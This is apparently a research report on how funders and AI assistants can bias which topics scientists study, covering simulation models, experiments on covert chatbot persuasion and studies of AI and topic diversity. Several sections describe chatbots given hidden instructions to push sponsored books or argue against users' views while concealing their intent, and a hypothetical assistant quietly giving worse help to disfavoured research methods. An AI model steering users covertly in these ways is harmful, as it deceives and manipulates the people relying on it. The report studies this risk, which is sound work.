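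Over 400 rounds, the learning company still often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead them to agree on the opposite. This result answers the objection, but the second model also helps the company because only funded scientists produce results. When the company is the sole funder, it has chosen the author of every study. Adding a second funder who picked scientists at random made the company much less effective. The scientists then usually reached the truth, but more slowly, and in some runs they never fully agreed.

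*Bending pharmaceutical science* (Beyermann, 2025) argues that drug approval rules restrict companies by reducing the variety of acceptable methods they can exploit. If the FDA had required evidence on deaths, no number of company-funded studies of extra heartbeats could have won approval for a drug. But when a regulator chooses the wrong measure, the error spreads to everyone, and the industry helped choose the measure used for antiarrhythmic drugs.

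### Why rewarding merit made things worse

Independent money, an obvious remedy, increased the bias in Holman and Bruner's model. They added a public agency, like the US National Science Foundation, that funded scientists on merit. The agency judged merit by productivity, and the company had already made its chosen scientists more productive, so the agency ended up "disproportionately funding individuals with industry-favorable biases".

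In the earlier example, the company raised the five scientists' share of output from 25% to 44% by adding 500 units in all. Suppose a public agency now adds another 500. If it backs the five most productive scientists, who are the same five the company backed, their share rises to 55%. If it divides the money equally among all 20, their share falls to 40%.

Holman and Bruner did find that merit funding helped if the agency ignored industry-funded output when it assessed productivity. In the example, all 20 scientists would then look equally productive at 75 units each, and the agency would have no reason to prefer the company's five. This dilutes the company's influence but doesn't remove it, since 40% is still well above the original 25%.

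It also requires the agency to know which output the company paid for. In the model, the agency has this information. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could get it, because scientists disclose their financial interests so poorly. The missing disclosures in papers from Coca-Cola's and Mars's projects support their doubt.

### Selective sharing

A sponsor can also leave the scientists alone and try to influence the people who listen to them. The tobacco industry did this in 1954, when it sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this tactic selective sharing, which means passing on only the genuine results that favour one side.

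Their model again has scientists testing treatments and sharing results. An established treatment works half the time. A new one works slightly more often, say, 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. The model adds policy makers, who do no research themselves and form their beliefs from what some of the scientists tell them. It also adds a propagandist, who reads everything the scientists produce and sends the policy makers only the studies in which the new treatment succeeded less than half the time.

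Every study in the model is sound. The propagandist depends on chance, because an honest test of a better treatment sometimes comes out badly, especially if the test is small. If the true success rate is 55%, the observed rate falls below half in about 26% of studies with 10 patients, about 13% of studies with 100, and less than 0.1% of studies with 1,000.

The harm a misleading study does depends on how Bayesian policy makers respond to it as they weigh whether the new treatment's success rate is 0.55 or 0.45. Each success multiplies their odds in favour of the treatment by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides the odds by the same number. A study's effect therefore depends only on its successes minus its failures. That difference averages plus one for ten-patient studies, but about minus three for the misleading ones.

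Suppose 20 scientists each run a ten-patient study of the new treatment in every round. On these numbers, about five of the studies will mislead, and together they give the propagandist a balance of roughly minus 16 to pass on. A policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists gets plus ten, which is too little to offset this, and becomes steadily more convinced of something false. One who listens to all 20 gets plus 20 and slowly learns the truth. The break-even point is about 16 scientists. If the studies have 100 patients each, listening to two scientists is enough on average.

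Weatherall and colleagues ran their simulations 1,000 times for each combination of settings and found the same pattern. In many cases all the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The policy makers did better when studies were bigger, when the treatments differed more, and when they listened to more scientists. They often did worse when the field had more scientists but they still listened to the same number, because the extra scientists gave the propagandist more flukes to use.

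Two features of the model favour the propagandist. The policy makers start with an average confidence of only 25% in the new treatment, and they count a study twice if they hear of it from both its author and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend the double counting as realistic because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. They report that removing it weakened the propagandist but didn't change the general pattern. In the worked example, removing the double counting lowers the break-even point from about 16 scientists to about nine.

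The propagandist can also pay for research and publish only the failures, a strategy Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. Suppose it can afford to treat 1,000 patients with the new treatment. On average, 550 treatments will succeed and 450 will fail, so an honest report of all the results would show 100 more successes than failures. The results the propagandist can report by publishing selectively depend on how it divides the patients into studies.

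| Patients per study | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies expected | Balance the propagandist can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 450 | −450 |
| 10 | 26% | 26 | about −79 |
| 100 | 13% | 1.3 | about −8 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.001 | about 0 |

Small studies are useful to industry even when they are much larger than a study of one patient, which no journal would print as evidence against a treatment. Academic science produces many small studies without industry's encouragement, because universities reward scientists for publishing often and grants are limited. Weatherall and colleagues argue that this makes selective sharing the better strategy for industry in large fields. Selective sharing costs little, carries no risk of an unwelcome result, and keeps industry's name off the research.

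In a related model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one study from each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than when the journalist reported two studies at random, and in many settings much more slowly. The same reasoning applies to lecturers, people who write literature reviews, and AI assistants that summarise a field, because they also choose which results other people see.

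In this model, selective sharing changes what policy makers believe but does not change the research agenda. But funding committees are in much the same position as the model's policy makers, because they rely on results they did not produce and have no time to read in full. A committee that wrongly believes a treatment has failed will not fund more work on it.

### Industrial distraction

Even the full set of studies on one cause can mislead people who hear too little about another. The tobacco industry publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. *Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2025) uses probability theory to explain how a true finding like this can help a sponsor.

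Freeborn and O'Connor's main example is obesity. Suppose people begin by thinking it 60% likely that sugary drinks are driving obesity up, and 40% likely that inactivity is. They treat these as separate questions, so learning the answer to one wouldn't change their view of the other. Freeborn and O'Connor set the probability of a rise in obesity at 0.1 if neither is a cause, 0.8 if only one is, and 0.9 if both are.

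People then learn that obesity has in fact risen. This makes both causes more likely. To update the belief about drinks, Bayes' rule compares the four possible combinations:

- drinks and inactivity are both causes: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.216
- only drinks are: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288
- only inactivity is: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128
- neither is: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024

The four numbers add up to 0.656. The first two, which cover the cases where drinks are a cause, add up to 0.504, so the new belief that drinks are a cause is 0.504 divided by 0.656, or about 0.77.

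Suppose a soft-drink company now funds good research proving that inactivity does cause obesity. This rules out the second and fourth combinations, leaving 0.216 for both causes and 0.128 for inactivity alone, so belief in drinks as a cause falls to 0.216 divided by 0.344, or about 0.63. It falls even though nobody has said anything false or mentioned drinks. Statisticians call this "explaining away", because inactivity now accounts for part of the rise in obesity and leaves less for drinks to explain.

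This person has learned something true and drawn the correct conclusion from it, since 0.63 is the right answer given what they know. They would normally count as better informed, but Freeborn and O'Connor argue that the harm comes from how the company chose the evidence. It looked for a true cause that few people were thinking about and paid for research on it, while nobody paid for as much research on drinks. Their argument is convincing, but it means that the arithmetic alone cannot identify a distraction, because an honest public health agency that funded the same research on exercise would produce the same fall from 0.77 to 0.63.

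The fall also depends on the causes being substitutes, so that either is enough to explain the outcome. Suppose instead that drinks and inactivity raise obesity only in combination, so that obesity rises with probability 0.9 if both are causes and 0.1 otherwise. Proof that inactivity is a cause would raise belief that drinks are too, from about 0.86 to 0.93. A company whose product does most of its harm in combination with another cause would therefore be unwise to publicise that cause.

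Freeborn and O'Connor describe a second kind of distraction, which concerns the effects of a policy. Suppose more wind power has an 80% chance of limiting global warming, valued at +1, and a 50% chance of harming birds, valued at −1. The expected value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If new research raises the chance of harming birds to 90%, the expected value drops to −0.1 and the policy looks like a mistake. The research may be accurate, but someone who heard only about the birds near turbines would not know that fossil fuels do far more damage to bird life.

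Distraction and industrial selection often occur together, because the easiest way to get research on a distracting cause is to fund somebody already working on it. Freeborn and O'Connor also point out that the same distortion can arise by accident (drift, in this report's terms), from the values of scientists and journalists or from the algorithms that determine what people see on social media.

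### An AI assistant in the sponsor's place

In the industrial selection model, F is extra output, and money is one way to provide it. An AI assistant that finds papers, writes code and drafts proposals also raises a scientist's output. Whoever controls the assistant could therefore favour a method by giving more help to the scientists who use it, or disfavour it by giving them less.

Suppose a field has two equally common methods, and an AI assistant gives users of the second 10% less help, perhaps by finding fewer of the relevant papers or writing code that needs more fixing. If output is proportional to help, those users produce 10% less. If newcomers then choose methods in proportion to output, the ratio of second-method users to first-method users shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each generation. After ten generations, the ratio is about 0.35 to one, and the second method's share of the field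 has fallen from 50% to about 26%.

This calculation is an illustration and does not forecast anything. It assumes that:

- everybody in the field uses the same assistant and nobody switches
- output is exactly proportional to help
- newcomers replace the whole field in each generation and copy methods only according to output
- nobody adopts the second method because it gives better answers
- no funder steps in to support it

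Some of these matter a great deal. If only a fifth of a scientist's output depends on the assistant, the gap in output is 2% and the share after ten generations is still 45%. If a generation is the five years or so it takes to train a doctoral student, ten generations take about half a century, and few AI products are likely to keep the same bias for that long.

Chance can also outweigh a bias of this size. In a field of 20 scientists, with each newcomer copying somebody at random, chance typically moves a method's share by about 11 percentage points in a generation, while the assistant's first push moves it by less than three. In a field of 2,000, chance moves the share by only about one point, and the push still moves it by nearly three. An operator could therefore rely on the effect only in large fields.

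A company grant leaves a record and usually an acknowledgement in the published paper, which a public agency can at least try to take into account. Worryingly, help that the assistant did not give leaves neither. An agency that rewarded productivity would give less funding to users of the second method and add to the bias, as in Holman and Bruner's model. It could not correct for this without knowing how much better the assistant might have served them.

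The arithmetic holds even if no one intends the bias. An assistant might give poor help with a rare method just because its developer had few examples to train it on. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a community with no hostile operator, in which a single AI system gives every agent who consults it the research strategy of whichever agent is currently doing best. The simulation tracks the agents' average success and, separately, how long their strategies stay different. The second measure matters because scientists who agree too soon may settle on a wrong answer. To steer such a community, an operator would need to change only the rule for deciding which agent is doing best.

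### What a model can establish

All of these models show what is possible. In Holman and Bruner's model, every scientist is honest and the field still goes wrong, so a company can no longer argue that its funding must be harmless because the scientists it funded were honest. Weatherall and colleagues claim slightly more than bare possibility for their own model. They say it shows how something could "potentially" happen, because historians have documented the tobacco industry using the same tactics. They accept that modelling alone cannot establish that the tactics caused the delay in regulating cigarettes.

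Models of this kind can't show how large the effect is in a real field, because the modelers choose the numbers, sometimes for convenience. Weatherall and colleagues say they chose their settings partly based on how long the simulations took to run. A gap of five percentage points between two treatments, or an F of 100, does not describe cardiology or nutrition. To estimate the size of industrial selection's effect, researchers would have to measure how much methods vary in a field, how faithfully students copy their supervisors and how much extra output a grant produces.

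Researchers have begun to look for traces of selection in published work. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examines how selectively technology companies invest in researchers, and reports that research with industry ties is skewed in its topics. Industrial selection would produce such a skew. As with the topic counts in food research, though, showing that it did would require evidence of what each researcher was studying before the funding arrived.

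With an AI assistant, the least certain number is how closely scientists' work follows the help they get. A 10% difference in help might change almost nothing if they notice poor suggestions and ignore them. But if they tend to take what the assistant offers, a difference in its suggestions could change what they study as well as how much they produce.

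## Can an AI assistant steer people's choices without their noticing?

People often accept an AI assistant's suggestions when they have asked it for help with a choice. In one experiment, an assistant that secretly favoured certain books made shoppers much more likely to choose them, and most shoppers didn't notice. In another, an assistant that secretly argued about a government policy for two months barely changed anyone's mind. No published experiment appears to have tested either approach on scientists deciding what to study.

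### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books each person saw to count as sponsored. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and someone picking blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

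Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. A second had hidden instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third had the same instructions, but the researchers warned participants beforehand that it would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". A fourth had instructions to persuade people subtly enough that they would not notice any bias.

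| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
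| Persuading chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The chatbot's wording affected shoppers' choices far more than position on the page, which had little effect. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuading one changed the choice of about one shopper in three, and the one hiding its intent changed the choice of about one in seven. Hiding the intent therefore made the persuasion much less effective. The warning and labels reduced the effect much less, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. All five models were about equally persuasive.

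After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and those who had then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. The 9.5% is therefore an average score, not the share of people who noticed bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% of people reported bias, and about two-thirds of the books they named were sponsored. When it didn't hide its intent, 22.3% reported bias, and 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

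These scores probably understate what people noticed. Participants who saw the word "Sponsored" still scored only 35.1%, perhaps because they didn't think of a labelled promotion as bias. But the published figures imply that about 12% reported bias even on the search page, which contained no persuasive text. Compared with that baseline, the chatbot that hid its intent aroused hardly any extra suspicion.

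Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, and the share did not differ reliably between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. Most people who had kept their book still kept it, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot had produced real conviction. That conclusion seems too strong. Roughly two-thirds of participants had preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most can't have cared much about their choice. The share keeping their book also fell five points after the reveal, from about 35%, so around one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

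The persuading chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books, but its treatment of the other books seems to have mattered more. It added caveats and warnings to them, or described them flatly, giving no reason to read them. These two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any kind of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation. The chatbot rarely made demonstrably false claims. The finding is relevant to suppression in science because a lukewarm summary of a paper contains no false statement for anyone to catch.

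### Eight weeks of arguments about basic income

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

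For the next eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everybody. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction, and some of these people had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

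In a study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers also treated answers to one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as votes in a referendum. The overt conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign shifted it by one point, which they could not distinguish from zero.

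The weak result arose because the covert chatbot rarely got to make its case, not because chatbots argue badly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that a conversation with a leading model raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 points, compared with about 14 for a campaign video. But after five weeks, the covert chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested money-related topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the treated group never encountered basic income, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

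Rarity is only part of the explanation. After adjusting for people who never saw the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the overt one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. A passing mention is a weak argument, and the sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an overt one.

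Treated participants were also slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this would annoy some customers and gain very little. Pushing harder would be easier to notice. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it.

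### Why the results differ

The chatbot could try to steer the shoppers in every conversation because they had asked for a recommendation. With the voters, who were planning trips or asking about the news, it had to wait until they mentioned jobs or money.

The chatbot selling books also controlled the options. It fetched five titles at a time, one of them sponsored, and shoppers knew about them mostly from its descriptions, because the researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. The voters could learn about basic income from other sources. They also already had an opinion on it, which the chatbot was trying to reverse, while few shoppers would have had strong feelings about a novel they had never heard of. It is much easier to change how people rank unfamiliar options than to change a belief they already hold.

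A side experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests how much it matters whether a discussion of the subject takes place. During the introductory month, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, from a single guaranteed discussion. The subject was different, so the comparison is rough, but the result is consistent with the book experiment.

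### Would it work on scientists?

Covert persuasion in politics is difficult mainly because the relevant topic rarely comes up, but this is much less of a problem in research. The ChatGPT sample showed that scientists already ask for help with their reading and sometimes with what to investigate. Nobody seems to have counted how often a typical scientist asks about research directions, but it must be far more often than voters bring up basic income. An AI research assistant also supplies many of the options, as the book-selling chatbot did.

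Scientists have other protections, however. They are experts, they talk to colleagues, and they usually take months to settle on a project. There is some evidence on each of these, but none of it involves a deliberately biased assistant.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had language models propose hypotheses based on scientists' recent papers, then asked those scientists to rate them. 6,749 took part. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own ideas. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, although they didn't rate them lower on novelty, feasibility or likelihood of being true. An assistant would probably struggle to get an established researcher to pursue an unfamiliar idea.

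To suppress an idea, the assistant only has to make one familiar option look slightly worse than the others. In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how likely they thought it was to be true as on its novelty or its feasibility. A few extra caveats about an idea's chances, like those the persuading chatbot attached to unsponsored books, could therefore make scientists less willing to pursue it. This is a conjecture, since Bao and colleagues did not bias any of the proposals, and saying that one would pursue an idea requires no commitment to do so.

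Junior scientists may be easier to influence. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran a trial on 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They picked a random half and emailed each paper's authors AI-written feedback. Over the next month, the average number of revised versions rose from 0.039 to 0.044 per paper. The effect was clear among authors with shorter careers and less-cited work, but not among more established ones. This is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison of the groups would be. The control group also got no email, so a reminder that the paper existed may explain part of the increase.

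Feedback had a much bigger effect when it reached people in the middle of a task. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had an AI system comment on peer reviews that scientists had just submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers changed 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of control reviews. Editing a review is less work than revising a paper, so some difference from the preprint trial is to be expected. Reviewers also knew that the comments came from AI, and the system was designed to improve their existing points rather than suggest new ones. The trial shows that working scientists act on an assistant's advice, but it didn't test whether they would change research topics because of it.

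Colleagues can protect a scientist from being steered only if they don't get their information from the same assistant. A supervisor who has read widely for thirty years may well ask why a student's list of possible projects leaves out an obvious one. If the whole laboratory uses the same assistant, everyone's list may have the same gap, and their agreement will make the gap look reasonable.

The slow pace of research can weaken an AI assistant's influence, but it also gives the assistant more chances to steer a scientist's choices. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, found that only 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, and Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign that covert persuasion built up from week to week. A single nudge would probably have faded by the time a grant application was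 due. But scientists' judgements of ideas also vary without any nudge. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The scores varied so much that one person's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points out of ten to count as a real change. Someone this unsure is likely to ask again, which gives a biased assistant another chance to influence them.

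A research project also grows out of many quick decisions, such as which five papers to read this afternoon or which analysis to try first. These decisions resemble choosing a book much more than choosing a career's work does, because they take minutes, the scientist often has no firm view, and the assistant supplies the list of options. If covert steering works on scientists at all, it probably affects these decisions first and the choice of topic only indirectly.

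An older trial shows that a convenient source can affect the wording of scientific papers without its readers knowing they are part of an experiment. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) had PhD students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, then uploaded a random half and held back the rest. Journal papers published afterwards moved towards the wording of the uploaded articles, by about one meaningful word in 830. The change appeared in introductions, results and conclusions.

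Methods sections showed no significant change, which might mean that chemists took their framing, but not their experiments, from Wikipedia. Thompson and Hanley caution against that conclusion because they looked only at papers published within about nine months of when the articles were uploaded. Most of those experiments were probably under way before the articles existed, so a study of steering would have to run for longer.

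### The missing experiment

No trial has yet secretly biased an assistant and then recorded which papers, methods or topics scientists choose. Some studies come close. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen papers an early lead in popularity to see whether they would keep attracting attention, but all the readers were AI agents. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from either a language model or a person. This shows that scientists will accept random assignment in their real work, but they did not choose their ideas, and a trial of steering would need to observe that choice.

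A suitable trial could borrow from both the book and the basic-income experiments. The organisers would give scientists a good research assistant for a year or more, with a month to get used to it. Independent experts would list ten open questions in each scientist's subfield that they considered equally promising, and the organisers would draw two from each list at random. In the treated group, a hidden instruction would make the assistant describe those two briefly and with extra caveats, but never falsely. The control group's assistant would not have this instruction. Without steering, about a fifth of the choices from each list should fall on the two drawn questions, just as a fifth of blind choices fell on sponsored books.

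The organisers would then track increasingly important choices: which papers the scientists opened, which methods they tried, what they proposed to funders, and what they were working on a year later. The people classifying these choices should not know which questions had been drawn. The organisers would ask everyone, including the control group, whether the assistant had seemed biased and against what, and pay for correct answers. Comparing the groups' answers would distinguish detection of the bias from general suspicion. Finally, the organisers would reveal the instruction and see who went back to the neglected questions.

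The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth finding. If steering cuts the share of new projects on the drawn questions from 20% to 10%, about 200 scientists in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. Detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900 in each group. Colleagues influence one another, so everyone in a laboratory would have to be in the same group, which means more scientists are needed. With five scientists per laboratory and a correlation of 0.1 between their choices, the 900 would rise to about 1,260. Bao and colleagues recruited several times that many, although only for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes.

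A second version could give the biased assistant to everyone in some laboratories and to only one person in others. If the lone users' choices shifted less, that would be good evidence that colleagues help protect people from the assistant's influence.

The harder problem is ethical, because the trial might divert somebody's career. Using only equally promising questions would limit the harm, and participants could agree in advance to use an assistant that might be biased. Velez and colleagues gave a similar warning, telling participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Such a warning would make scientists more watchful than usual, so a clear effect would be strong evidence that steering works, but a null result would be weaker evidence that it fails on scientists who haven't been warned.

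## Has AI use already changed which topics scientists study?

There has been no trial of a biased assistant, so the best evidence comes from published papers and grant proposals. It suggests that work done with AI covers a slightly narrower range of topics than other work. It does not show that AI assistants have narrowed science as a whole, and the largest study of general change after 2022 found little. None of these studies tested for deliberate steering, so any narrowing they found is presumably unintended drift.

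### Papers that use AI

The best-known figures come from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and used a language model to identify those whose titles or abstracts showed AI use. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others.

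Much of the threefold gap reflects existing differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't. Hao and colleagues matched scientists who adopted AI in the third year of their careers with others who had been equally productive until then. By the tenth year, the adopters were publishing only about 10% more.

The study identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total. The most common methods included older techniques for sorting data and neural networks for analysing images, and most of the AI was not the kind that answers questions. Language models appear among the methods in recent years, and a separate check of papers published since 2023 gave consistent results, though Hao and colleagues call those results preliminary. But the study would count a chemist who asked an AI assistant for ideas as not using AI if the abstract didn't mention it, so it is weak evidence about AI assistants,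 though good evidence about AI as a research instrument.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that can be treated as a position in space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field, found the centre of each group and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. It was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

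The abstract describes this as AI adoption shrinking "the collective volume of scientific topics studied", and the University of Chicago's summary of the study uses similar words. That goes beyond what the team measured, because they compared two groups of papers and did not count topics or follow one group of scientists as it took up AI. Even if AI papers cluster tightly, science as a whole need not lose any topics, as long as other scientists keep working on everything else.

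AI could make topics disappear only by drawing scientists away from them, which may be happening. AI papers were more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. Hao and colleagues found almost no relation between AI use and how well cited or well funded a topic was. But data cannot fully explain why AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers, because they did so even when the team compared topics with similar amounts of data.

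The study's other main finding is that papers citing the same earlier paper cited each other 22% less often if the earlier paper used AI. Hao and colleagues call this a fall in "engagement" between scientists and interpret it as "lonely crowds" gathering around popular topics. Another possible explanation is that many AI papers offer a method, and a geologist and a cancer researcher who borrow the same method have no reason to cite each other. The papers that cited an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited other papers, which fits this explanation.

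### Grant proposals

Research on grants bears more directly on AI assistants. Qian, Wen and colleagues' *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined about 5,700 confidential proposals, including rejected ones, that two large American universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIH. It also covered the public abstracts of about 131,000 grants the two agencies had awarded. The researchers estimated how much of an abstract a language model had written by comparing its word frequencies with those of abstracts from 2021 and of GPT-3.5's rewrites of those 2021 abstracts.

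Qian and colleagues then used embeddings again to measure each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts within each year by that distance. Abstracts with a lot of language-model text (the 75th percentile) ranked about five percentile points lower than those with little (the 25th) at the NSF, and about four points lower at the NIH, meaning that they looked more like what the agency had just funded.

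Two checks strengthen this result. Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's grants with the same investigator's other grants, so the result can't arise merely because cautious scientists are more likely to use AI. They also had a language model rewrite old abstracts without changing the science, and the distances barely changed, so writing style doesn't seem to explain the result. But they acknowledge that they still can't tell cause from effect, since a scientist might write an ambitious proposal unaided and use AI for a routine one.

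At the NIH, proposals with a lot of language-model text were also about four percentage points more likely to win funding, but at the NSF there was no clear difference. If AI use does cause both effects at the NIH, the agency's awards will move towards what it has funded before, and each year's awards will then influence the next year's. This could happen even if every reviewer were human and fair, much as rewarding productivity amplified the bias in the model of industrial selection. The NIH grants with more language-model text produced about 5% more papers, but not clearly more highly cited papers.

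### Whole disciplines

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in entire disciplines, using the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They found that trends mostly did not change after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. For example, certain words became more or less common, but papers did not start using fewer scientific terms.

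Bekkerman and colleagues measured the diversity of topics by recording how often each scientific term occurs in each paper. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no terms in common. The team averaged this distance over 100,000 random pairs of papers for each discipline and year. The average is always close to 1, because two random papers share few terms, but it falls if a discipline's range of topics narrows.

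It hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, but the fall began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2022. Computer scientists were converging on AI as a subject. "Large language models" was not among the field's thousand most common terms in 2015 and ranked 21st in 2025.

Research in the health and life sciences at first seemed to narrow much faster after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of the similarity between articles came from standard statements about licences, ethics approval, shared data and author contributions. Removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the apparent narrowing.

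This matters for any study that measures topics by counting words, but the filter may have removed too much. Its list includes "study design", "experimental design" and "statistical analysis", which scientists might use more if their methods really had become more similar. In health sciences, some sign of narrowing remained after filtering. One test favoured a faster decline after 2022 by about seven to one, but this evidence disappeared when the team left out 2025. The team reasonably concludes that this should not be read as a lasting change. However, medical research takes a long time to reach print, so a delayed effect would look the same, and three years of data are too few to tell which it is.

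### Do the findings conflict?

| Study | What it compares | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Papers that mention using AI and papers that don't | Distance from the centre of a sample to its farthest paper | 4.63% shorter for AI papers |
| Qian and colleagues | Grants with more and less language-model text | Average distance from the agency's grants of the year before, as a rank | About 5 points lower at the NSF and 4 at the NIH |
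| Bekkerman and colleagues | Whole disciplines before and after 2022 | Average difference in terms between random pairs of papers | Little change in most disciplines, unclear in health and life sciences |

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Only Bekkerman and colleagues followed whole disciplines from year to year. Qian and colleagues ranked grants against others from the same year, so the average rank is about 50 however narrow or broad that year's grants are. Their result therefore can't show that either agency now funds a narrower range of research than it did in 2021.

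The range of topics AI users study could also narrow without noticeably changing the average distance between papers in a discipline. Suppose AI made a fifth of all health papers 5% closer to one another and changed nothing else. Only one random pair in 25 would consist of two of these papers, so the average distance would fall by 0.2%, or about 0.002. The health data cannot rule out a drop of up to 0.003 below the earlier trend. If AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, as in the *Nature* study, only about one pair in 18,000 would consist of two AI papers, and the average would hardly change.

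The full-text study does provide evidence against a dramatic change. If AI assistants had already pushed most scientists onto a few subjects, the averages would have fallen sharply, and they did not.

### Which papers AI tools choose

If AI is shifting which topics scientists study, literature tools are a likely route, because scientists use them to decide what to read and cite. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports on the references that ten models suggested. The suggested papers that actually exist had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the four fields studied had between 50 and 100. This comparison exaggerates the bias that AI adds, because human authors also prefer to cite well-known papers.

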